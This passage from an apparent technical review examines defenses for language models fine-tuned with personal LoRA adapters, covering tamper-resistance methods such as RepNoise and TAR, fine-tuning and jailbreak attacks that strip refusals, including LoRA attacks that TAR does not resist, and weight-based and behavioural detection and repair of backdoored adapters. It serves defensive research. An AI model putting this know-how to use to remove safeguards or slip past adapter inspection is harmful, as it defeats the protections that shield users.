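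The method is also very sensitive to its own settings. The researchers searched a grid with 630 possible combinations. Starting from the best one, they changed a single setting at a time and repeated the strongest attack:

| Setting changed | Best value | Harmfulness | Other value | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the hardening | 0.00002 | 0.12 | 0.00004 | 0.74 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.78 |
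| β | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| β | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

Oddly, more hardening gave less protection. Rosati and colleagues suspect the noise term, because it acts on every activation of every token in all 32 layers, and they suggest applying it to a smaller summary of the activations. Changing only the random seed could also defeat the defense, and Qi and colleagues later found the same when they varied the seed of the attack.

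The amount of data also matters. The strongest attack raised harmfulness to 0.73 when the developer had only 1,000 pairs, and to 0.68 with 2,500. The pairs take some work to produce because each harmful answer needs a safe counterpart. RepNoise also needs a model that already refuses harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B without safety training, it reduced harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but training on 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate brought it back to 0.63.

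Good settings for one model don't necessarily suit another. The Qwen models needed a hardening rate of 0.001, fifty times the best rate for Llama-2-7B-chat, and a β of 0.25. A phone maker that replaces its base model several times a year might have to search for new settings and rerun the attacks used to test them each time.

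## Adversarial meta-learning

RepNoise alters the model before release and cannot control what happens once an attacker starts training. The second main hardening method simulates the attack during hardening. The developer's program repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures the damage, and adjusts the original so that the next attack achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues call their version Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. TAR reverses an older technique for making models easy to train.

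### Training a model to be easy to train

Meta-learning trains a model's weights so that they will do well on a new task after a little more training, whereas ordinary training optimizes them for the current task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) gives a simple, general method for this that puts one training loop inside another.

The inner loop copies the current weights θ and trains the copy on a few examples of one task, i:

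θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the error on that task, ∇Lᵢ its gradient, and α the learning rate. The outer loop tests the trained copies on fresh examples and changes the original weights to reduce the copies' total error:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

where β is a second learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to θ. The program then throws the copies away and starts again with new tasks.

In one experiment, each task was to reproduce a different sine wave from a few of its points. After meta-learning, a small network could adapt to a new wave from five points and estimate parts of the curve where it had none. A network that had only been trained on many waves beforehand could not. The meta-learned network also kept improving over several steps, although the outer loop had optimized only its performance after one. Hardening must carry over to longer attacks in a similar way, because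 a developer can feasibly simulate only short ones.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues, one of whom was Finn, turned the recipe around. Henderson and colleagues wanted a starting point from which training on a harmful task would go no better than training from random weights, while a useful task still worked. They called the result a self-destructing model. Their outer loop makes this change:

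θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_desired − (1/K) Σ ℓ_harmful,k)

The first term is the error on the useful task. The second is the error on the harmful task after each step of a simulated attack, averaged over the K steps. The minus sign makes the program increase this second error.

The researchers tested this on BERT-tiny with a collection of professional biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn the harmful task from ten examples.

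On a task with only two answers, the model can maximize its error by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker can then recover the right answers just by swapping the labels. The program therefore fits the best simple correction to the model's outputs before it measures the harmful error, and this helped a little.

The simulated attacks helped far more. The test attacker tried 50 combinations of settings, training for up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the search six times. The attacker did about as well with the hardened model as with random weights, however many examples it had. Sixteen simulated steps were enough to produce this result. Without simulated steps or the correction, the method reduces to an older one that only removes information about the harmful task from the model's representations. The older method had no apparent effect on the attacker, which agrees with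 a later counterexample by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, in which a model whose representation held no harmful information recovered it in one step.

This demonstration used only one pair of classification tasks and a model hundreds of times smaller than those on phones. The simulated attacker used ordinary fine-tuning, and Henderson and colleagues listed adapters among the stronger attacks that future work should include.

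### How TAR works

When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the self-destructing method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, training became unstable. Capping the harmful error helped, but the model still lost a lot of general ability. TAR keeps the two loops and changes what the outer loop measures.

Before the loops start, the developer gives the model an initial safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering yet. To keep the model from spreading weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first scrambled its representations of text on the subject. Their procedure assigns each token a fixed random vector and pushes the token's activations toward it in every layer, while ordinary training on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities. This is similar to RepNoise. To make refusals resist tampering, they started with the chat model's existing safety training.

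Each round of hardening then has four steps:

1. The program picks one of several prepared attacks and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, with 64 examples in each.
2. At intervals during the attack, for instance every four steps, it measures the copy's tamper-resistance loss on harmful text that the attack did not use.
3. It measures the retain loss, which shows how much the original model has lost on harmless text.
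4. It discards the copy and adjusts the original weights to reduce both losses.

Measuring at intervals saves a lot of work because one 64-step attack includes every shorter attack along the same path. The prepared attacks differ in their data and learning rate, and there were six for biosecurity.

The objective is to find the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

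where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack and E is the average over the prepared attacks. The constants λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance, at 4 and 1 for biosecurity. The retain loss itself has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text x. The other part is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text, h_θ(x), and its activations on the same text before the loops began, h_θ₀(x).

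### Avoiding the gradient of an attack

The fourth step raises a practical problem. The program has to know how a small change in the original weights would alter the loss after the attack. For an attack of a single step, with attacked weights θ′ and learning rate α, the exact answer is

(I − αH)∇L_TR(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. A 64-step attack produces a product of 64 such factors. With eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Programs can work with H without writing it out, but doing so through a long attack on a large model is still impractical.

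TAR uses a first-order approximation, which leaves H out. It treats the attacked weights as the original weights plus a fixed displacement, measures the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it directly to the original weights. This ignores how the starting point changes the course of the attack, which seems to be what the method is meant to control.

Some evidence suggests that the omission is harmless. Finn and colleagues compared the exact and approximate versions on a task where a network learns to recognize five kinds of image from one example of each. Accuracy was 48.7% with the exact gradient and 48.1% with the approximation, which made the computation about a third faster. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from measuring the gradient after training instead of before it. Their networks were tiny compared with Llama, so this result only loosely supports TAR.

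The approximation probably gets worse as the real attack outlasts the simulated one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyzes an attacker who uses plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η. If the real attack has T_test steps and the simulated one T_train, with T_train no larger than T_test, the relative error of the approximate gradient is at most about

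η[M₁T_test + M₂G(T_test − T_train)]

M₁ and M₂ measure how sharply the attacker's and defender's losses curve, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Lengthening the simulated attack reduces the second term.

Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice when they hardened models with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Longer simulations kept a real attacker's error high for longer. But their method, TAR, runs a new attack for every adjustment to the model. At 64 steps each, its 750 rounds for biosecurity come to 48,000 steps of simulated attack, run on eight large graphics processors. The 2026 paper proposes PATCHER, which runs a longer attack once and reuses its displacement for several adjustments.

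### Why entropy worked better

The choice of tamper-resistance loss turned out to matter a great deal. Maximizing the attacker's prediction error, as Henderson and colleagues did, can make training unstable because the error has no upper limit. For each token, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

Capping the error left a second problem. The hardened model's error was enormous during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but then fell quickly and stayed low. The outer loop had worsened the attacker's starting point without making the rest of the attack any harder.

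TAR maximizes entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Llama-3 has 128,256 possible tokens. If it assigns them all equal probability, the entropy reaches its maximum of log 128,256, or about 11.76, and the attacker's error has the same value whatever the text. With this loss, the program eventually kept entropy high throughout the simulated attack.

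Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to keep the attacker's error high throughout training, whereas the older loss raised only the starting error. They support this by comparing training curves, but they don't prove that maximizing entropy must have this effect. The loophole that Henderson and colleagues found may be part of the explanation. A model can have a huge prediction error because it is confidently wrong, and its wrong answers still carry information about the right ones. If a model assigns every token equal probability, its output contains no such information.

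In one test, an attacker trained the TAR-hardened model on biology text for 1,000 steps, and its error never fell below 7. The same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the error of a model protected by an earlier method, LLMU, down to the level where knowledge usually returns. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the attack on TAR with the training examples in different orders, the error stayed high for about 500 steps and then varied from run to run, as Qi and colleagues had found in an independent re-test.

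### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure what the attacks recovered. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts write multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts asked about related knowledge, such as the methods a weapon builder would have to learn first.

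The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which TAR's tests used, has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in the first version. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 1,273 of them are about biology and 408 about chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cybersecurity. As a check, Li, Pan and colleagues gave two models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models.

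A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Tamirisa and colleagues hardened a separate model for each subject. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two in 24. They ran each attack for 500 steps with each of three random seeds. The attacks varied the data, the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP, and general accuracy on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the subject.

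| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General, no defense | General, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The biosecurity result is the most informative because the original model scored highest on that subject. On average, the attacks recovered only a small part of what hardening had removed. In the first version of the paper, models with four other defenses scored between 57.2% and 60.1% on biosecurity after the attacks, while the model with TAR scored 31.3%. The average covered 28 attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000.

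The abstract originally stated that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Tamirisa and colleagues also changed this claim, to hundreds of steps, in the version they published at a 2025 conference.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the protection lowered general accuracy by 12.6 points for the biosecurity model, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity. Other researchers have since reported losses too. RepNoise lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score on the full MMLU exam by one point. Tamirisa and colleagues could reduce the drop in accuracy by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general accuracy was 62.5%, but biosecurity accuracy after the attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

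They also tested the two stages of the method separately:

| Biosecurity model | General accuracy | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Nearly all the resistance came from the simulated attacks. The initial safeguard mainly lowered the score before anyone attacked the model, and it reduced general accuracy by almost eight points. Tamirisa and colleagues consider both stages essential, but someone interested only in protection that survives further training could reasonably omit the initial safeguard.

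In the third row, without the initial safeguard, the model had less biosecurity knowledge after the attacks than before them, although most of the attacks were meant to increase it. The attacks were evidently damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where TAR kept hazardous knowledge low, general accuracy after the attack was also low. They accept this because they hold the attacker, not the developer, responsible for keeping a tampered model useful. This damage is also why they warn harmless users about restricted material in training data.

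### Results on refusals

Few people will train a personal adapter on weapons research, but any adapter might weaken refusals. The refusal results therefore matter more for phones than the weapons results do, but they are much less impressive.

For refusal training, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Entropy would be the wrong target because a refusal has to be coherent. The DPO loss is low when the model favors the refusal over the harmful answer more than a fixed reference copy does. In each of 100 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 64 steps and then measures this loss. By the end of hardening, the attacked copies preferred the refusal almost every time.

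Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model by fine-tuning it on Toxic-DPO, a set of 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. They ran five attacks, each with ten passes through the data, and then tried jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals) from the HarmBench collection. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded and the model's score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation.

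| Model | MT-Bench | Jailbreaks before attacks | Jailbreaks after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

After the attacks, 63.9% of the jailbreaks worked on the TAR model, a small improvement on the 72.5% that worked on the model without hardening. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR, but both of its tables give 63.9%.) The attacks weren't especially long, since ten passes through 541 conversations take about 170 steps with 32 examples in each step.

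The TAR model was also easier to jailbreak before the attacks, with a rate of 31.4%, more than twice that of the model it came from. Its conversation score was 1.8 points lower, even after the researchers gave it 100 steps of ordinary training to restore its abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues say that safety before tampering was not their priority and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. Representation Rerouting, which changes how the model represents harmful prompts, would be a candidate because the model trained with it was by far the safest before the attacks, although it was the least safe after them. On a phone, TAR would be a poor trade because every owner would get a weaker assistant from the first day, while the benefit would be modest and limited to owners whose training resembled an attack.

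It isn't clear why near-perfect results in the simulations carried over so poorly to the test. The test attacks used different data and ran longer. It is also easier for a model to prefer a refusal over one particular harmful answer than to refuse a cleverly worded request. If the defense works only against attacks like the simulated ones, that would be a serious problem for personal adapters, because the developer never sees their training data.

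TAR did worse in a later comparison. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports nine combinations of attack data and test questions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Attacks succeeded between 72% and 97% of the time against TAR, and between 25% and 76% against a model with plain supervised fine-tuning. The plain model did better in all nine combinations. The paper promotes a rival defense and the model is much smaller than Llama-3-8B, so TAR may not have had suitable settings. Still, the small gain on refusals doesn't carry over to every model.

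### The weakness to LoRA

All of TAR's simulated attacks changed every weight in the model. In the biosecurity tests, 24 of the 26 attacks did the same. The other two trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is not robust to such attacks.

This is one of many possible gaps for open models, and it has little effect on the average of 35.2%, but it is the main case for personal adapters because people usually build them with LoRA. The refusal tests don't cover LoRA at all, since all five of their attacks also changed every weight.

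TAR has this weakness even though full fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that LoRA can. TAR trains against particular paths through the space of possible weights, and LoRA follows a different path. An attacker who fine-tunes all the weights may never reach the ones that a LoRA attacker finds.

Tamirisa and colleagues think later work could easily fix this, and they have some reason for optimism. Earlier versions of TAR had been broken by an attack that combined a phase of harmless training with a phase of harmful training. When they added a 64-step version to the simulations, biosecurity accuracy after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, where lower is better. The average over all the attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. Simulating LoRA attacks might help in the same way. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes another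 defense, AntiDote, which already trains against a second network that generates harmful LoRA weights.

Repairs of this kind depend on someone finding the successful attack first. Developers can anticipate LoRA, but not every mixture of messages, notes and ratings that people will train on. In the original paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested only one kind of harmless training, fine-tuning on economics texts. This raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model's economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, while its WMDP score fell slightly. So a hardened model can learn a harmless subject and keep its protection, at least at the very low learning rate of 0.000002, a fifth of the rate in the phone study. Tamirisa and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the refusal model.

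## The case for inspecting each adapter

Hardening a base model depends on predicting how people will train it, and that prediction can be wrong, as TAR's prediction about LoRA was. Inspection avoids this problem because it happens after the adapter has been trained.

### What inspection offers

An inspector who has both the base model and the adapter can examine the exact weights that will run, W + sBA, whether the adapter came from 36 film tags, a year of email or a second network that generated it in one pass. The inspector can also send the combined model dangerous requests to find out whether the adapter makes it comply.

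The inspector can also repeat the check after every update. If nightly training of an adapter eventually wears down the base model's protection, a nightly check could catch the change within a day.

Inspection can also improve after the base model's release. When someone discovers a new kind of harm, the inspector can add test prompts for it the same day. Hardening the base model against that harm requires releasing a new one, which existing adapters won't fit.

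Finally, hardening may reduce the number of unsafe adapters, but only inspection can identify the ones that remain.

### Reading the weights

The quickest kind of inspection examines only the adapter's weights, without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) describes an attempt to screen adapters shared on public sites such as Hugging Face for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger could talk to such a model for a long time and notice nothing.

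The detector examines the adapter's change to a matrix, ΔW = BA. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of these patterns, from strongest to weakest. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix.

The program can find the nonzero singular values of BA without computing BA in full. It splits B into Q_B·R_B and the transpose of A into Q_A·R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one. The matrix R_B·R_Aᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA. At rank 16, it holds 256 numbers instead of the millions in BA.

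The detector computes five statistics for each matrix:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the share of the strongest pattern, σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy, −Σπⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσⱼ, which is high when the patterns are about equally strong
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme

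With 16 equally strong patterns, each has a share of 6.25% and the entropy is log 16, or about 2.77. If one pattern accounts for nearly all of the change, its share approaches 100% and the entropy approaches zero. A backdoor is a simple rule, so the researchers expected it to concentrate the change in a few patterns.

The statistics come from the four attention matrices of one late layer. Attention is the part of a layer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and its matrices are the query, key, value and output projections. Five statistics for each matrix make a signature of 20 numbers. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

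Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean adapters and 100 with planted backdoors. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones. Individual statistics were less reliable, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.98 when averaged over the four matrices. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

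The test set didn't resemble personal adapters. The clean adapters had learned from public collections of instructions, school mathematics and reading questions, and each bad one had learned to react to one of two fixed triggers. None had learned from a person's history. An adapter that gradually stops refusing may also have no concentrated pattern to find. The sample is small for a system with millions of users. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

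*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that needs no labeled examples of good and bad adapters. It takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change from two matrices in every layer. As the model handles normal prompts, the method measures how closely the activations line up with each direction, and it flags any prompt that pushes one of these measurements outside its previous range. In nine tests with backdoored models, it flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with triggers and under 1% of harmless ones.

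This method could suit a phone, where it could run continuously beside the model. But a loss of refusals doesn't depend on a trigger, and the method was less reliable on broader changes. When Zhong and Raghunathan used it to spot questions about topics a model had been trained to forget, it caught between 36% and 95% of them, depending on the model. The models came from research on backdoors and forgetting, so they didn't resemble personal adapters either.

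### From the shape of an adapter to its behavior

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether the weights also show what an adapter was for. He built 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters, made by ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. For eight others he used DPO, the preference training that TAR also uses, but reversed the preferences so that the model learned to favor the more harmful answer in each pair. Six more learned to favor the less helpful answer. He made most of the rest without training, by writing a chosen direction straight into the weights.

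Paul's classifier used statistics like those above, along with the angle between each adapter's strongest directions and those of an average healthy adapter. It separated healthy adapters from the others, and each kind of adapter from every other kind, with an AUC of 1.00. He then gave the models 330 harmful requests. Models with reversed harmlessness training complied with 26.6% of them on average, and healthy models with 11.2%. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

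This is the most direct evidence that weights can reveal lost refusals, but it is weaker than the correlation suggests. All ten healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and the other fourteen from DPO, so the classifier may partly have detected the training method. Paul notes that the correlation mostly reflects which of the two groups an adapter belongs to. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored close to the maximum, although they complied with only 15.3% of the harmful requests. On a phone, many of the flagged adapters would have been hardly more dangerous than usual.

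The classifier also failed completely on the adapters made without training. After learning from DPO adapters, it rated every untrained adapter as healthier than any DPO adapter. The models with those untrained adapters could no longer write coherent text, so the failure may be weak evidence about working adapters. A more serious limitation is that Paul made every adapter for the experiment. Any drift in a personal adapter would arise naturally. Paul states that the method is untested on such drift, which he expects to be harder to detect.

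### Testing the model's answers

Behavioral inspection means running the model with its adapter and examining its output. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared it with weight inspection on 34 adapters, four clean and 30 with backdoors. All of them trained a small Qwen model to recognize prompts meant to hijack an AI system. The behavioral test put each of 21 phrases in front of the test prompts and measured how often this changed the model's verdict from malicious to harmless.

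When the list included phrases similar to the trigger, the test caught all 30 bad adapters without a false alarm. Without such phrases, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic used. A test of the weights also caught all 30, by measuring how much the size of the change varied between matrices.

The two tests gave different results when Lelle tried them on other models. The behavioral threshold worked on a larger Qwen model without adjustment, while the AUC of the weight test fell from 1.00 to 0.65. Even on the original model, a weight threshold set for rank 16 missed every bad adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A phone maker using the weight test would have to recalibrate it for each new base model, which would require new bad adapters. The test set was again very unlike a collection of personal adapters, since its four clean adapters all did the same narrow job.

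In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent to inspect fine-tuned models. The agent could question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, read the training data and write code. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. It audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, all on OpenAI models, 20 times each. The table gives the share of attack audits that it flagged, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

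| Tools available to the agent | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The best result required the training data, which the owner of a personal adapter wants to keep private. Without the data, the agent missed most attacks. But these results probably understate how well a benchmark would work on ordinary users' adapters. Egler and colleagues chose attacks in which every training example looks harmless, and several of the resulting models misbehave only after a special cue. Someone who has accidentally weakened a model's refusals hasn't hidden anything. If the model now complies with one harmful request in ten, it will comply with about 33 of the 330 in the benchmark, which an inspector could hardly miss.

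The agent also gave high risk scores to many of the harmless fine-tunes, sometimes for good reason. A model trained on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues count its high score as a false alarm because nobody intended harm. For a personal adapter, the same score would be a correct detection. This model is probably the closest example in these test sets to the problem an ordinary owner might have.

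A fixed set of prompts can still miss a lot because, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) points out, a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. A careful audit therefore tries many variations of each prompt. The paper proposes fine-tuning 3% to 25% of a model's weights on a suspected behavior, which makes the behavior easier to see if it is already present. This method distinguished models with a hidden behavior from otherwise identical ones when two standard kinds of prompting did not. Because an inspector has to suspect the behavior first, the method is better for follow-up inspection than for routine screening.

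Researchers could build a more relevant test set from per-user adapters like those that Sui and colleagues trained to study personalization. Such adapters share much of their structure, which might make an abnormal one easier to spot. Adapters from phones should also be more uniform than those on public sites. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) ran a basic audit on a random sample of 80 public adapters, and only six passed. Common faults were a mismatch with the intended base model and a change close to zero. A phone maker that supplies the training software controls the base model, the rank and the file format, so it could largely avoid such faults.

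### Repairing an adapter

Detection alone doesn't make a model safe, as Li and colleagues note in their survey. But deleting a personal adapter always restores the base model exactly. If the phone keeps earlier copies of the adapter, it can return to the last one that passed inspection, and the owner loses a few days of personalization.

Repair is meant to remove only the damage and keep the personalization. *SLDR* (2026) groups repair methods into four kinds: those that restore selected parts of the weight change; those that roll back, disturb or prune weights; those that retrain briefly on safety examples; and those that intervene while the model is answering.

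There is evidence that refusals can be recovered after training removes them. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six models on up to 100 harmful examples each, which removed their refusals. A simple probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the models' activations. This is limited evidence that refusals are recoverable, since models that never had safety training separate the two kinds of request almost as well. However, the refusals came back when the researchers replaced the activations of one sufficiently late layer with those of the original model, which suggests that the later layers can still produce a refusal if they receive the right input.

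*CSULoRA* is an example of repair by calculation alone. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the difference between a safety-trained model and the version before that training, and find the main input and output directions of this difference. They then divide the adapter's change into four parts, according to whether its inputs, its outputs, both or neither lie along those directions. The part where both do stays as it is. The method multiplies each other part, b, by

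γ_b = 1/(1 + λ_b), where λ_b = E_b/(E_both + 0.05·E_total)

Here E_b is the energy of part b (the sum of its squared entries), E_both is the energy of the part that stays, and E_total is the energy of the whole change. A part that is large compared with the part that stays shrinks the most. Since λ_b cannot exceed 20, the method keeps at least 1/21 of each part, or about 5%. The last step rewrites the result as an adapter of the original rank.

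Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on two small models they had fine-tuned on 20,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse and its average score for following detailed instructions, the skill the fine-tuning was meant to improve. Safe LoRA is an older repair that projects parts of the adapter onto the safety directions and discards the rest.

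| Model | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, instructions | Gemma, harmful compliance | Gemma, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models and weakened the new skill on only one. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but didn't help on Llama. The test counts any answer without a recognizable refusal phrase as compliance, so it doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. The researchers planted the harmful examples because harmless training didn't consistently damage refusals, and they didn't test the method on purely accidental damage.

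Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favorable result from an independent test in *You Snooze, You Lose*. When they applied CSULoRA to adapters for eight professional fields, harmful compliance fell only from 54.1% to 43.6%. They were promoting a rival method, but they also offered an explanation. They trained pairs of adapters on the same material, one with added safety examples and one without, and treated the difference between the two as a safety correction. The average cosine similarity between corrections for different fields was 0.028, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. If a medical adapter's correction doesn't suit a legal adapter, a single set of safety directions may not work for adapters trained on different people's email.

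Their own method trains a network on such pairs to convert an unsafe adapter into a safe one. In their main tests, it reduced harmful compliance from about 70% to 13%. On 14 adapters that other people published on Hugging Face, harmful and coherent answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. None of these adapters was personal, and some were published specifically to remove refusals. But the difference between the two results is a good reason to distrust repair figures from adapters that researchers made themselves.

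Lee and colleagues found something similar with a simpler repair, which removes the two strongest patterns from the weight change. It restored refusals on four models after short training runs that changed only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training made the repair less effective, and a detector that used singular values missed most of the failed repairs. A phone should therefore retest the model's answers after any repair and delete the adapter if the model still fails.

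### Who has access to the adapter

A person or program has to examine each adapter, and its weights can reveal what it was trained on. *W2T* (2026) shows that a simple classifier can use the weights alone to predict attributes of the training data, such as facial features in the pictures the adapter learned from. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own training, such as what topic it covered. These tools would help an inspector, but they would also reveal a good deal about the adapter's owner.

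The phone could instead inspect the adapter itself. Computing 20 statistics takes little work, and the phone could run a few hundred test prompts while it charges. It could then repair or delete a faulty adapter without reporting anything to the developer. This answers most of the privacy objection for ordinary users, but hardening has the advantage against a person who trains an unsafe model on their own computer, because that person can skip the inspection.

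### When unsafe adapters are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the target fault is rare. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose people have 10 million personal adapters and 1% of them, or 100,000, are unsafe. A detector catches 95% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It finds 95,000 unsafe adapters and misses 5,000. It also flags 198,000 of the 9.9 million safe adapters, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

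Now suppose that hardening the base model first reduces the unsafe share to 0.2%, or 20,000 adapters, and that the detector is as accurate as before. It finds 19,000 of the unsafe adapters, misses 1,000 and raises 199,600 false alarms.

| Protection | Unsafe adapters left undetected | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0 | – |
| Hardening alone | 20,000 | 0 | – |
| Inspection alone | 5,000 | 198,000 | 32% |
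| Both | 1,000 | 199,600 | 9% |

Combining a tamper-resistant base model with inspection leaves by far the fewest unsafe adapters, but 91% of the flags are then wrong. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all adapters were safe to begin with. The share of correct flags falls because there are fewer unsafe adapters to find, which is a sign of success, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong ten times in a row may stop looking carefully.

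Repeating the inspection every night makes this worse. If the detector's mistakes were independent from night to night, about 45% of the owners of safe adapters would get at least one false alarm within a month. The real figure would probably be lower, since an adapter changes little overnight and the detector would tend to give the same result as before. Still, a nightly check needs a much lower error rate than a single check.

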